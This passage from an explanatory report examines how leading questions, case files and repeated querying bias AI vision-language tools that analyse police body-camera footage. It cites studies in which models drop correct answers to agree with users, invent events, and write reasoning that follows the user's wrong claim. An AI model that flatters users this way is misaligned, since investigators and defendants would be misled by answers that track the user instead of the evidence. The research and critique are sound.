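Phrasing an objection gently did little to protect correct answers. Strong objections changed 33 percent of them on average, moderate ones 24 percent, and suggestive ones 27 percent. A detective who only wonders aloud whether an object might be a knife could affect the answer about as much as one who says it is one.

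GPT-4o mini's low average flip rate is misleading. The rate was 46 percent when the cue came in the opening question and averaged about 9 percent across the other six conditions. An investigator's theory is most likely to appear in the opening question, so anyone choosing a tool from these results should look at the flip rate for that condition before the average.

Models changed their answers most often when asked what would happen next (about 23 percent of the time) and least often when asked where a scene took place (about 10 percent). Much of what investigators want to know is closer to the first kind of question. For example, judging whether a man reaching into his jacket is going for a weapon is partly a prediction.

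These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times. The videos were also deliberately chosen to be hard. Zhou and colleagues ran the smallest Qwen2.5-VL on a larger pool and kept the videos on which it most readily gave up correct answers and least readily accepted true corrections, so its own 45 percent is partly a result of the selection. When they repeated the selection with a model from a different family, 88 percent of the videos were the same, so the difficulty seems to lie mostly in the videos rather than in the model.

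### Models that write out their reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one might expect this to help because they have to go through the evidence first. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five such models on 462 questions about still images. Each question asked the model to read the time on a clock face, answer yes or no about a pathology slide, solve a maths problem with a diagram, or make a judgement about people in a photograph that invites racial stereotyping.

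The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure. They then asked those questions again while the user suggested a particular wrong answer in one of five ways: as a bare statement, as a personal belief, with great confidence, on the authority of an expert, or as something other people agree on. The pressure came either in the same message as the question or in a second message after the model had answered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model replaced with the user's wrong one.

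| Model | Bare statement, with the question | Great confidence, with the question | Average of all five, with the question | Average of all five, after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 31 | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53 | 25 | 37 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 14 | 40 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79 | 18 | 43 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67 | 53 | 60 | 54 |

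The bare statement was the most effective pressure on every model except Mistral Small 4, which changed slightly more answers when the user said that others agreed. This is surprising, because a person would normally give more weight to an expert. Perhaps a model treats "The clock shows 4:20" as a fact about the task, whereas "I'm absolutely certain it shows 4:20" presents the time as an opinion. When Islam and colleagues tested other wordings of each kind of pressure, the bare statement still came first and the appeal to authority second, but the order of the weaker three was less stable.

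The last two columns give mixed support for letting a model answer before telling it anything. When the pressure came after the first answer, Grok's average fell from 37 to 11 percent, while Claude's rose from 40 to 51 percent. An investigator would have to know how her model responds to the timing of the pressure.

The pathology questions produced the highest rates, but they also have the weakest baseline. The answers are yes or no, so coin tosses would get about 75 of the 150 right, and the five models got between 79 and 99. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, more than half of those correct answers were lucky guesses. Dropping a guess when the user disagrees is a smaller fault than dropping something clearly visible, but it still matters for body-camera footage. Models often work near the limit of what they can make out in that footage, so many of their answers will be close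 to guesses, and a statement from the user can determine them.

### Whether the reasoning is evidence of looking

A tool that prints its reasoning gives a reviewer something to check. For example, its output might include the steps that a man's right hand moves to his waistband, that a thin object reflects the street light, and that the object is therefore probably a blade. These steps don't prove that the model examined the footage and came to its own conclusion.

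Islam and colleagues found that the models' reasoning shifted along with their answers. A panel of AI models judged whether each chain of reasoning had moved towards the user's claim without testing it against the image. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 200 by hand and agreed closely with the panel. On average, the rate of shifted reasoning was within little more than one percentage point of the rate of changed answers. When the pressure came after a first answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning shifted in this way in 96 percent of the pathology cases.

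On the clock questions, the change usually appeared first in the description of the image. The model described the clock's hands in a different position than before and reasoned correctly from that position. This finding is tentative because the panel was less reliable at locating where the change began. The pattern resembles the FBI examiners' circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

Islam and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning produces its wrong answer or merely accompanies it. They took the cases in which a model had changed its answer under all five kinds of pressure and replaced the distorted reasoning with the model's own earlier, correct reasoning. They kept the image and the user's wrong statement, and asked the model only for a final answer. This corrected 79 percent of the answers on the maths problems but only 31 percent on the pathology slides.

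In the maths problems, then, the answer depends heavily on the written steps. On the slides, about seven in ten answers remained wrong even though the reasoning directly above them was right, presumably because the user's statement was still in the prompt. Identifying what a man has in his hand is more like reading a slide than solving an equation. A plausible written account of the hand, the street light and the blade is therefore weak evidence that the footage determined the answer, especially if the question already contained the word "knife".

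A model can answer fluently about footage it never received. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions about videos, then asked the same questions without the videos, using prompts that still referred to one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra gave a definite answer to 98 percent of the questions that the missing video would have settled. Without the video, the ten models still got between 24 and 42 percent of those questions right, because the wording of a question often narrows the answer to a common object or action.

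### The newest models on video

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models than the other studies mentioned so far, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips of everyday activity, most about half a minute long. For part of the benchmark, they took about 200 questions that the clips clearly answer and changed one thing at a time in the wording.

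One change was to ask directly about a wrong suggestion, as in "Is it an accordion?" GPT-6.1 Terra agreed with 2 percent of these suggestions, Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1 percent, and small open models with between 6 and 31 percent. Another change was to ask about something else while presupposing an event that the clip does not show, as in "After the lamp goes out, …". GPT-6.1 Terra treated the event as real in 47 percent of cases and Gemini in 41 percent.

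The question "When does he draw the knife?" presupposes a knife, so a model can answer with a time without checking whether there was one. "Is he holding a knife?" also suggests a knife, but makes its presence the thing to check.

Likelihood ratios, which the previous section used for fingerprints, show how much the form of the question matters. When asked directly, GPT-6.1 Terra agreed with 98.5 percent of correct suggestions and 2 percent of wrong ones. Its "yes" was therefore strong evidence, about 49 times as probable when the suggestion was true as when it was false. When the question took an event for granted, the model accepted 47 percent of the false events. Even if it had accepted every true one, its acceptance would be very weak evidence, only about 2.1 times (1/0.47) as probable when the event had happened as when it had not.

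*PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test that asks image models where an absent object is, distinguishes two kinds of error. A model may take a real object in the picture as evidence for the missing one, for example by describing a phone in the man's hand as the knife. Or it may cite nothing visible and assume the object exists because the question mentions it. A reviewer who checks the clip quickly is likely to miss the first error, since someone expecting a knife will see something dark and narrow in the man's hand. The second should be obvious to anyone who plays the clip.

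The 1 and 2 percent rates look far better than those in Islam's table, perhaps partly because the models are newer. But Islam's users asserted the wrong answer, while Zhang's only asked about it, and Zhang's clips made the right answer plain. Suggestion had more effect when the clip did not contain the answer, as it does when fingerprints are smudged. In those cases, GPT-6.1 Terra adopted a wrong suggestion 6 percent of the time, Gemini 11 percent, and two of the small models more than 70 percent.

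A low error rate can also produce many false sightings in a long search. At OmniEye's settings, forty hours of footage is divided into 5,760 windows. If software asked "Is he holding a knife?" about each window and wrongly answered yes 1 percent of the time, it would return about 58 false sightings.

Models can also invent events that the footage doesn't show, even when the question isn't misleading. Body cameras often start recording after the trouble has begun, so investigators ask what happened before. Under an ordinary prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer only 48 percent of the questions that the clips could not answer, and Gemini declined 39 percent. In one clip, a man is already at a desk when the recording starts. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, described what he had done beforehand, while Gemini answered that the clip did not show it. Questions beginning with "why" were especially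 likely to get an invented answer. When asked why someone in a silent clip had turned her head, models gave a sound as the reason.

### Why models go along with the user

The usual explanation is that training rewards models for agreeing with the user. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer typically trains it further on pairs of answers so that it produces the kind people prefer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't, so a model trained on enough of these preferences learns to agree.

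Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open text models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training: learning to predict text, learning from sample conversations, and learning from people's preferences. They ran three tests of sycophancy at every stage, which made nine comparisons. After learning from sample conversations, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by about four points on average.

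One of the three tests measures something close to the flip rate. The model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user then argues for a wrong answer. Tülu 3, a model with eight billion parameters, changed 59 percent of its correct answers before training on sample conversations, 51 percent after it and 45 percent after preference training. Preference training seems to have made this model slightly harder to mislead. OLMo 3 was the one exception on this test. Its rate rose from 61 percent after training on sample conversations to 64 percent after preference training, and then to 68 percent after a last stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems.

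These are small models that handle only text. Preference training could matter more in the large commercial models, whose developers do not publish their intermediate stages. Still, the results count against the idea that rewarded agreement is the whole cause. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Writers usually take earlier statements in a text for granted, so a story that mentions a knife in one sentence seldom denies it in the next. A model trained to continue text would pick up that habit without being rewarded for agreement.

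Zhang's results fit this explanation better than a tendency to please the user. In another variation, the user claimed that the video clearly showed the answer when it didn't. The claim made none of the five models tested much more likely to answer, and under the ordinary prompt all five declined more often. Specific content in the question, such as an accordion or a lamp going out, did influence them.

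Rahman and colleagues cite Shuo Li and others, who found that vision models also give too little weight to the image in the later stages of processing, so the text has more influence on the final wording.

### Remedies inside the model

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried a prompt that lets the model answer directly, guess while stating its uncertainty, or reply that the video cannot settle the question. On questions that gaps in the footage made unanswerable, GPT-6.1 Terra's rate of declining to answer rose from 48 to 78 percent, and Gemini's rose from 39 to 86 percent. Both still answered nearly every question that the clip did settle.

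The same instruction did not reliably stop models from accepting false events built into the question. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 41 to 13 percent, but GPT-6.1 Terra's stayed at about 46 percent, and the smallest open model's rose from 38 to 71 percent. OmniEye's standing instruction to mark things as not determinable is of this type, so it may help, but a buyer could not assume so without testing that particular model.

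Training can make a model more cautious, but it is easy to overdo. Zhang and colleagues trained an open model on 546 extra examples. When the examples taught it to refuse whenever the evidence was incomplete, it also refused 16 percent of the questions that the video clearly answered, up from 3 percent. When they taught it to use visible clues to make a guess and label it as one, such as "probably a guitar, because of the strings", it made appropriate guesses on 40 percent of the questions with such clues, up from 2 percent, and needless refusals did not increase. They did not report whether either version resists leading questions better.

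Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training. In *key-frame selection*, software picks out the relevant frames and the model answers from those alone, so it has less irrelevant material to sort through. This lowered flip rates by up to 22 percent. The method could still mislead investigators if the software judges relevance by the question. Given "When does he draw the knife?", it will favour frames with hands and shiny objects, and it may drop the earlier frames in which the man takes out his phone. The answer would be better grounded in the selected frames, but the investigator's theory would have influenced which frames were selected.

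Their other remedy, *steering*, changes the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a model represents the text and images so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect the activations for replies that agree with the user and for replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction that roughly corresponds to agreeing. While the model is answering, they shift its activations h the opposite way by some amount α:

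h′ = h − αv

Yang and colleagues found the direction in their text models using 450 questions, each with a pair of answers that differed only in the letter of the chosen option. One answer agreed with the user and the other didn't. They confirmed that shifting the activations one way made the models more sycophantic and shifting them the other way made them less so. Zhou and colleagues report that steering substantially reduced sycophancy, even in the video models that were easiest to sway.

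Steering has two drawbacks for police work. It requires access to the model's internals, which a force that rents a commercial model over the internet does not have. Pushing a model away from agreement could also make it reject true corrections. Zhou and colleagues left true corrections out of their main analysis, so we can't tell from their flip rates how serious this problem is. Rahman and colleagues mention the same trade-off in earlier attempts to train sycophancy out of image models, some of which made the models too resistant to correction.

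Islam and colleagues restored a model's earlier reasoning, and a product could easily do the same by storing the reasoning from a neutral first answer and reusing it whenever the user pushes back. They present this as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a defence. It worked least well against the most effective form of pressure, a bare wrong statement. Its 31 percent success rate on pathology slides is probably a better guide to how it would perform on police footage than its 79 percent on maths.

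### The missing test on police footage

Nobody appears to have published a test of how models answer investigators' leading questions about real police recordings. The experiments on leading questions used cooking, clocks, pathology slides and short internet clips, and the experiments on police footage used neutral tasks. In UKBWV-27, for example, every system received the same list of 16 event types.

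Keita and colleagues came closest to testing this effect. They had OmniEye answer the eight questions on a form that supervisors in Rochester use to review footage, for each of two recordings. All sixteen answers cited specific windows of the recordings. This confirms that the citation system works, but not that the answers were right or that a differently worded form would have produced the same ones. In the project by Gupta and colleagues, software wrote the pointed questions, not investigators.

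EgoPolice could be used to test the effect of leading questions because it has second-by-second labels of what officers did. A researcher could pick clips in which no one draws a weapon, ask models "When does the officer draw his gun?", and count how often they name a time. Asking the same models "What, if anything, is in the officer's hands?" about the same clips would provide a neutral baseline. Measuring the effect of other case details in the prompt, such as a suspect's record, would need a separate comparison.

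## How the investigator's theory enters apart from the question

Suppose the detective investigating the stabbing avoids leading questions and types "What, if anything, is in his hands?" Her theory can still affect the answer, because the model has other inputs besides the question. The vendor wrote the tool's standing instructions, but she chose which footage to upload and what to search it for, and she may have added the case file to the prompt. She can also ask again if she doubts an answer, and she decides which answers go into her report.

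### The footage

The detective asks shops along her suspect's route home for their recordings from 11:00 to midnight. If another man left the bar at 10:50 and went the other way, he appears nowhere in her forty hours of footage, and no question about it will find him. OmniEye's question-free pass would miss him too, because it covers only uploaded footage. The answer "nobody else leaves with a knife" could therefore be correct for that footage even if another man did leave with one.

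The choice of camera matters too. On 14 July 2018, Chicago police stopped Harith Augustus, who was carrying a holstered gun under his shirt. He was getting out his firearm owner's card when an officer grabbed his arm from behind. He pulled away into the street, and another officer, Dillan Halley, shot him five times and killed him. The next day the police superintendent released a short clip from Halley's body camera and said the video "speaks for itself". The clip was titled "Aggravated Assault to a Police Officer" and zoomed in and froze on the holstered gun, according to The Intercept's *How Chicago Police Created a False Narrative After Officers Killed Harith Augustus* (2019), by investigators who dispute the police account. Dashboard-camera footage of Halley firing became public only 13 months later.

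The shooting remains disputed. Chicago's police oversight agency concluded that Augustus appeared to grip the gun's handle as he pulled away, CBS News reported, and the Chicago Sun-Times' *Jury rules in favor of CPD officers in 2018 fatal shooting* reports that a jury found for the officers in 2023. But a model that received only the released clip and a neutral question about what Augustus was carrying could correctly answer that he had a gun. The clip would give it little evidence of what Halley did, because a body camera doesn't film the person wearing it. Human viewers have a similar difficulty. Ristovska's *The problem with police body cameras* describes research in which people who watched an incident through a body camera were less likely to judge that the officer acted intentionally than people who watched it through a dashboard camera.

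### The search

Next, the detective searches for "man in grey hoodie running", because her suspect owns a grey hoodie. The tool favours clips of men in grey hoodies, and she may never see the man in the red jacket who ran first.

Some search models also return a result whether or not the event took place. In *Moment of Untruth*, Flanagan, Damen and Wray (2025) studied models that take a sentence and mark the start and end of the matching moment in a video. Given a video of someone eating dinner and a sentence about a gazelle leaping over shrubs, these models still pick a moment, because their designers assumed the event is always there. A search for "man draws a knife" would return whichever few seconds fit best, and the detective would watch them expecting a knife.

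Flanagan and colleagues added a component that decides whether the sentence fits the video at all. It rejected about 98 percent of the sentences that didn't fit, and the system became only slightly less accurate at finding real moments. Police searches are probably harder. To avoid accidental matches, the researchers chose mismatched videos for each sentence from the half of the collection least similar to it. A detective's wrong guess will usually be much closer to the truth, such as a knife when the object was a phone.

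Even a tool that can answer "no" makes mistakes. At the 1 percent error rate assumed earlier, a search of 10,000 clips, or about 70 hours of footage, returns about 100 false hits. If three clips show a knife and the software finds all three, only 3 of the 103 hits are correct.

The detective is looking for her suspect, so she won't treat the 103 hits alike. Among a hundred clips of people holding dark objects, there is a fair chance that somebody resembles him. The FBI's search for the Madrid fingerprint went wrong in the same way.

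Whether the errors are independent affects the spread around the average of 100 false hits, but not the average itself. If they were independent, the count would nearly always fall between 80 and 120. But clips from one camera share the same lighting and the same passers-by, so a man with a folded umbrella may cause errors in ten clips in a row. If errors always came in runs of ten, with the same average, a count of 40 or 160 would not be unusual.

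### The case file

Some forensic tools take the theory of the case as an input by design. *Scout* (2025) describes a tool for sorting digital evidence whose vision-language model can flag videos based on the context of the investigation. *Detection of Hate and Threat in Digital Forensics* (2026) describes a system that can change its decision about an image based on the accompanying text. The system's developers acknowledge that using context from forensic reports in the evaluation may have introduced subjective bias.

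Context is useful because a photograph of a kitchen knife means little to someone who doesn't know that there was a stabbing. But people with a theory choose what goes into the case file. As *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* points out, what police and prosecutors tell forensic examiners "may be incomplete or slanted".

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, measured how one false sentence beside an image affects a model's answer. On ordinary photographs, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 64 percent both with no text and with a vague false sentence, but 39 percent with a detailed one. When pictures that contradict common sense were paired with false sentences describing what one would normally expect to see, its score fell from 26 to 8 percent, although the prompt told it to prioritize the image.

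A note in the file that callers had mentioned a weapon might therefore have little effect, while a statement that the man "pulled a kitchen knife from his left jacket pocket" could have a large one. The vague sentences were also more hedged than the detailed ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of confidence.

The other five models, by contrast, all scored higher on the odd pictures with the false sentence than with the image alone. The sentence may have helped by telling them what the picture was about, or the improvement may have come from the accompanying instruction to put the image first. Scores also depended on which model wrote the false text. Google's Gemini wrote the original sentences, and when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent. A police force can't infer from these results how its own model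 would handle its own files.

Text that has nothing to do with the picture can also change the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, put passages from Wikipedia beside images and asked four small, older models yes-or-no questions. With the passages present, the models answered "yes" less often in most tests. A passage did more harm when a preceding line described it as "possibly related to the image". On one set of questions, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4 percent of its answers without that line and 42 percent with it. Material in a case file comes with a similar implication of relevance, since the file is supposed to be about the case.

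Wang and colleagues found that a simple equation describes most of the change. Let m₀ be the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to "yes" over "no" when it has only the image and the question, and m the same quantity once the passage is there:

m ≈ a·m₀ + b

For the model LLaVA-1.5, on questions about whether an object is in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so m = 0.55m₀ − 1.05. A "yes" survives only if m stays above zero, which requires m₀ to be greater than 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9. This means the model had to be about 87 percent sure of "yes" for its answer to survive an irrelevant passage. Few answers about a dark, shaky recording are likely to be that sure. A long, irrelevant file could therefore make a model miss a knife that is there, so case text doesn't always push the answer towards the investigator's theory.

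### Details about people

Irrelevant personal details in a case file can change how a model reasons about a crime. In *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) made murder mysteries neutral, then added details about gender, race or relationships that had no bearing on the solution, and tested whether the models' reasoning stayed stable. The details had some influence on every model. The largest model was the most stable, but several small models did better than much larger ones, so a police force can't solve the problem just by buying a bigger model.

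Race and gender affected the models' reasoning fairly little, but relationships affected it much more, especially hostile ones. Lee and colleagues think this is because developers have concentrated on bias about identity and neglected bias about relationships. The models may also have learned from human writing to give weight to a grudge, since a grudge often is a ground for suspicion. The hard-drive examiners who heard about the wage dispute may likewise have treated it as a possible motive.

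The models often labeled a detail irrelevant when it had already influenced their conclusion. Even when a model reached the right conclusion, the inserted detail had often distorted its reasoning. Someone who compared only the final answers would miss this. The reasoning matters in an investigation because detectives follow it up. If a model's explanation dwells on a quarrel between the suspect and the victim, the detective will probably ask people about it.

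Lee and colleagues used written murder mysteries, where the task is to work out who did it. The detective is asking a narrower question, about the man's hands, and the study did not test whether a grudge mentioned in the file changes how a model describes what is visible. Lai and Huang's results make it plausible that it could, at least in some models.

### Instructions and tasks that the vendor chose

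The detective doesn't write the tool's standing instructions and usually can't read them. OmniEye's instructions encourage caution, but another vendor could tell its model to look for evidence of criminal activity, and that accusatory instruction would then accompany every question, even a neutral one.

A vendor can also build the theory into a product's tasks. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, list 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could plausibly give to language models within five years. One is to extract the passages in a set of witness statements that corroborate each other. Another is to list the points the police must prove for a particular offence that a witness statement doesn't yet cover. Both would save time, but the first leaves out contradictions and the second assumes the offence is settled. An officer who runs the second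 before speaking to the witness again will arrive with a list of things it would be helpful for the witness to say.

Gupta and colleagues built a system in which software writes questions about a clip. One version learned which questions to prefer in training, where it earned a reward when another model judged its questions relevant to the video and good for an investigation. The question writer works from details that software has extracted from the recording, so if that software mistook a phone for a knife, questions about the knife would presumably score well.

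### The officer's voice in an AI-drafted report

Draft One writes its reports using only the audio from a body camera, so Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) advises officers to "narrate out loud" during a call, explaining what is going on, what they observe and what they are deciding. It also advises them to "echo back" what people tell them, because the camera records its wearer's voice most clearly.

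If an officer says "he's reaching, he's reaching" while a man looks for his wallet, the transcript records that the man was reaching but not that he was looking for his wallet. If the man mumbles that he squeezed past somebody and the officer repeats, "So you pushed him," the software picks up the officer's version more clearly. The software can also mistake background speech for events at the scene. Ristovska describes a Utah report that said an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up audio from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background.

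*Generative Suspicion*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, summarises a 2025 article on these reports by the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson. Ferguson is concerned, among other things, about the information the model receives besides the transcript. Before the software writes anything, the officer picks the recordings, chooses one of 12 preset types of crime, and enters how serious the charge is and whether there was an arrest. The vendor's hidden prompts also affect tone and word choice, and the system replaces some words with supposedly more objective ones. The model could therefore start writing with a felony charge, an arrest and the officer's commentary already in its input.

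Officers can also dictate further details afterwards, or have the software write a draft from dictation alone. Axon records that dictation took place but doesn't store its audio or text. The software can merge several officers' recordings into one draft, according to Axon's *What's new with Draft One*. If three cameras pick up one officer's shout, a reader of the merged account may think three officers noticed the same thing.

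The Augustus footage contains such a shout. None of the five officers switched on their body cameras when they stopped him, so the recordings have no sound from the encounter itself, according to Forensic Architecture's *The Killing of Harith Augustus*. The sound begins as he falls, and the first words are Halley's: "Police shot. Shots fired at the police." Good Morning America noted that nobody had fired at the police. Official accounts later labelled Augustus the "offender" and Halley the "victim".

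People produced those accounts, years before Draft One existed. But a program working only from that soundtrack would have had no information about the calm conversation, the card or the grabbed arm. Its main source for how the shooting began would have been a mistaken shout by the man who fired.

Axon expects officers to correct the drafts. The software leaves gaps for them to fill in, and a force can set it to insert obvious errors that officers must remove before submitting. Officers also sign a statement that the report matches their recollection. These checks should catch an officer who hasn't read the draft, but they won't catch a mistake the officer believes.

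A police report has always been the officer's account, and the officer's narration adds things the camera missed. This does no special harm when the report is plainly the officer's own, but it becomes a problem when readers take the report for an independent summary of the recording. They may not know that software was involved. The ACLU of Oregon describes a study in which 92 senior officers read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, and did no better than chance at telling which were which.

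An investigator's theory can also enter through a general chatbot, with even less material. According to HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness*, a US federal judge described an immigration agent who asked ChatGPT for a "professional narrative" of an encounter after giving it one sentence and several images.

### Asking again and choosing an answer

An officer who dislikes a draft can discard it, dictate some more and generate another. EFF, a US digital-rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One keeps none of the versions, so nobody can compare them later unless the force saves them some other way. A detective asking an AI about video can likewise discard an answer and ask again.

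Suppose that each time she asks what is in the man's hands, there is a 10 percent chance that the model wrongly answers "a knife". If she asks five times and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one false knife is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If she saves only the one answer that mentions a knife, a reader who knows the tool's error rate will put the chance of a false report at 10 percent, when it was 41 percent.

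The loss is easier to see as a likelihood ratio. Suppose the model also answers "a knife" 80 percent of the time when there is one. A single such answer is then 8 times as probable if the man has a knife as if he doesn't (0.8/0.1). In five tries, the model is almost certain to give that answer at least once if he has a knife and has a 41 percent chance of doing so if he doesn't, so the ratio is only about 2.4.

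The answers will rarely be independent, because the model and the footage are the same each time. If the model mistakes a shadow for a blade once, it may do so on all five attempts. In the extreme case, where the model always repeats its first answer, asking five times carries the same 10 percent risk as asking once. But the investigator may then treat five identical answers as five confirmations, when together they provide no more evidence than one.

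The truth will usually be somewhere in between, and it will vary from clip to clip. For example, the 10 percent might be an average over equal numbers of easy clips, with no risk of a false knife, and hard clips, with poor pictures and a 20 percent risk. Asking five times would then produce a false knife in about 67 percent of the hard clips and none of the easy ones, or about 34 percent of all clips.

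The risk can also exceed 41 percent if the detective asks all five questions in one conversation, because the later ones may work as pressure, like the "Are you sure?" that raised flip rates in the tests of video models. Asking each question in a new session avoids that. Changing the wording or the start and end of the clip makes the answers less alike, which brings the risk closer to 41 percent.

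*Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) applies the same formula to an examiner checking whether a particular tool cut a wire. She slides the end of the wire along a test cut from the tool's blade until the scratches line up. In the paper's example, the wire is 2 millimetres thick and the cut is 15 millimetres long with two sides, which makes at least 15 separate comparisons. A fine scan can distinguish about 40,000 positions, but neighbouring positions share nearly all their scratches, so those comparisons are far from independent. At an error rate of 0.7 percent per comparison, taken from a study of firearms examiners, even 15 independent comparisons carry a 10 percent risk of a false match. The examiner reports one conclusion and may think she made only one comparison.

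The detective may not think she is choosing between answers. After three replies of "a phone", she may reasonably suspect that the model is misreading the dark footage and try again. When the fourth reply is "a knife", which she believed from the start, she stops asking.

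## Which case information an analysis should take into account

The detective can reasonably object to keeping her theory from the model. An informant has told her that her suspect did the stabbing. If the informant is usually right, the tip makes it more likely that the dark object in the man's hand is a knife, so a model that has the tip should be right more often than one that doesn't.

### The case for using everything

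Philosophers call the rule behind her objection the *principle of total evidence*, which requires an inference to take account of all the relevant evidence available. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) quotes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought everybody would condemn a judge for disregarding relevant facts about a defendant. Statisticians sometimes reason similarly. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) points out that they often choose a method that errs slightly in one direction because its estimates tend to be closer to the truth.

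Some evidence supports giving analysts case information. In a 2017 experiment by Stevenage and Bennett, knowing the result of a DNA test sometimes helped people compare fingerprints, depending on whether that result pointed to the right answer. Curley and colleagues cite the experiment in *Reply*, a letter defending their earlier review. They argue that ignoring prior probabilities is a known error, called base-rate neglect. They add that an analyst who knows the case may notice that a result makes no sense and discover a mistake in the collection or storage of the evidence. But they don't recommend that analysts use such information until there are better experiments.

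### When agreement is a reasonable response

A version of this objection applies to sycophancy. When the detective types "I'm fairly sure that's a knife", she may have information the model wasn't given, so it would be reasonable for the model to give her opinion some weight. Counting every changed answer as sycophancy could therefore misclassify reasonable changes.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities, such as how likely a negotiation was to end a certain way. They asked with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third person, and with the same opinion from the user. They counted only the extra shift towards the user as sycophancy. In GPT-4o mini, the third person's opinion alone produced about four-fifths of the total shift. In Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, nearly all of the shift appeared only when the opinion was the user's.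 This method is generous to the models, because a stranger's unsupported opinion may not deserve much weight either.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar test on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took exam questions that a model answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied only the source of the claim. The models followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an expert, a reference work or the result of a lookup tool far more often than the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that it was trying to please the user.

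Shapira and colleagues then included questions where the added claim was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 27 percent of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 percent. The model that best resisted unsupported opinions also accepted few good corrections, and prompts that discouraged deference to the user lowered both rates. In two small open models, the researchers set 1,000 of the billions of internal weights to zero, choosing them only because they supported sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

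The results make it plausible that much sycophancy comes from a useful ability working too strongly. They don't justify how much the models update, and Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a user's word should get. Their questions were written, so the models had no footage to check the claim against. The finding about sources suggests that a detective's tip may influence a model more when it appears in an official-looking report in the case file than when she types it herself.

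### Who combines the evidence

If a model takes a tip into account when analyzing footage, a detective who already has the tip could count it twice, even if the model gave every fact the right weight. Forensic statisticians therefore have the analyst report a likelihood ratio for the item alone, which the investigator or the court combines with the other evidence.

Suppose the odds that the suspect did the stabbing are 1 to 20 before the detective considers either the tip or the video. The tip is four times as probable if he did it as if he didn't, and what the video shows is three times as probable. Then:

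odds after = 1/20 × 4 × 3 = 12/20

That is a probability of 12/32, or 37.5 percent. Now suppose the model had the tip in its prompt and described the footage more confidently than the picture justified, so that the report gives the video a likelihood ratio of 12. The detective doesn't know that the tip is already in that figure, and she counts it again:

odds after = 1/20 × 4 × 12 = 48/20

The probability is now about 71 percent. She has gone from thinking the suspect probably innocent to thinking him probably guilty, with no new evidence. If the informant later admits that he made up the tip, she can drop the factor of 4, but she can't remove the tip's effect on the video report.

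| | Video report based on the footage alone | Video report that absorbed the tip |
|---|---|---|
| She believes the tip | 37.5% | 71% |
| She learns that the tip was false | 13% | 37.5% |

Twelve is the right figure for the tip and the video together, so a report would do less harm if it disclosed that the figure combines them. But the analyst would have to know how much the tip had contributed, and neither people nor models can reliably tell. It is easier to run the analysis without the tip.

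Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the tip and the video are independent once we know whether the suspect did it. If the informant got his idea from a clip of the stabbing on social media, the detective will count the footage twice even if the model never receives the tip.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) shows how much prior knowledge can reduce the value of a statement. In its example, adapted from a real California case, police arrest a man running from a park where someone has stabbed a drug dealer. The man says he only witnessed the killing and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Pacific Islanders make up about 1 percent of the city's population. A consultant reports that an unidentified DNA profile from the scene would be extremely rare in most populations but much more common among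 Samoans.

Mortera and Thompson give the man a 5 percent chance of naming a Samoan if he were the killer and hadn't heard about the DNA. If the killer had heard, they put the chance at 100 percent, because he would choose the story that fitted. A truthful witness to a Samoan killer would name a Samoan either way. The statement is therefore 20 times as probable from a truthful witness as from the killer if the man hadn't heard about the DNA, and equally probable if he had. A model's report of a knife loses value in the same way if the prompt already mentioned one, because the model might have reported a knife whatever the footage showed.

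### Being right and being useful

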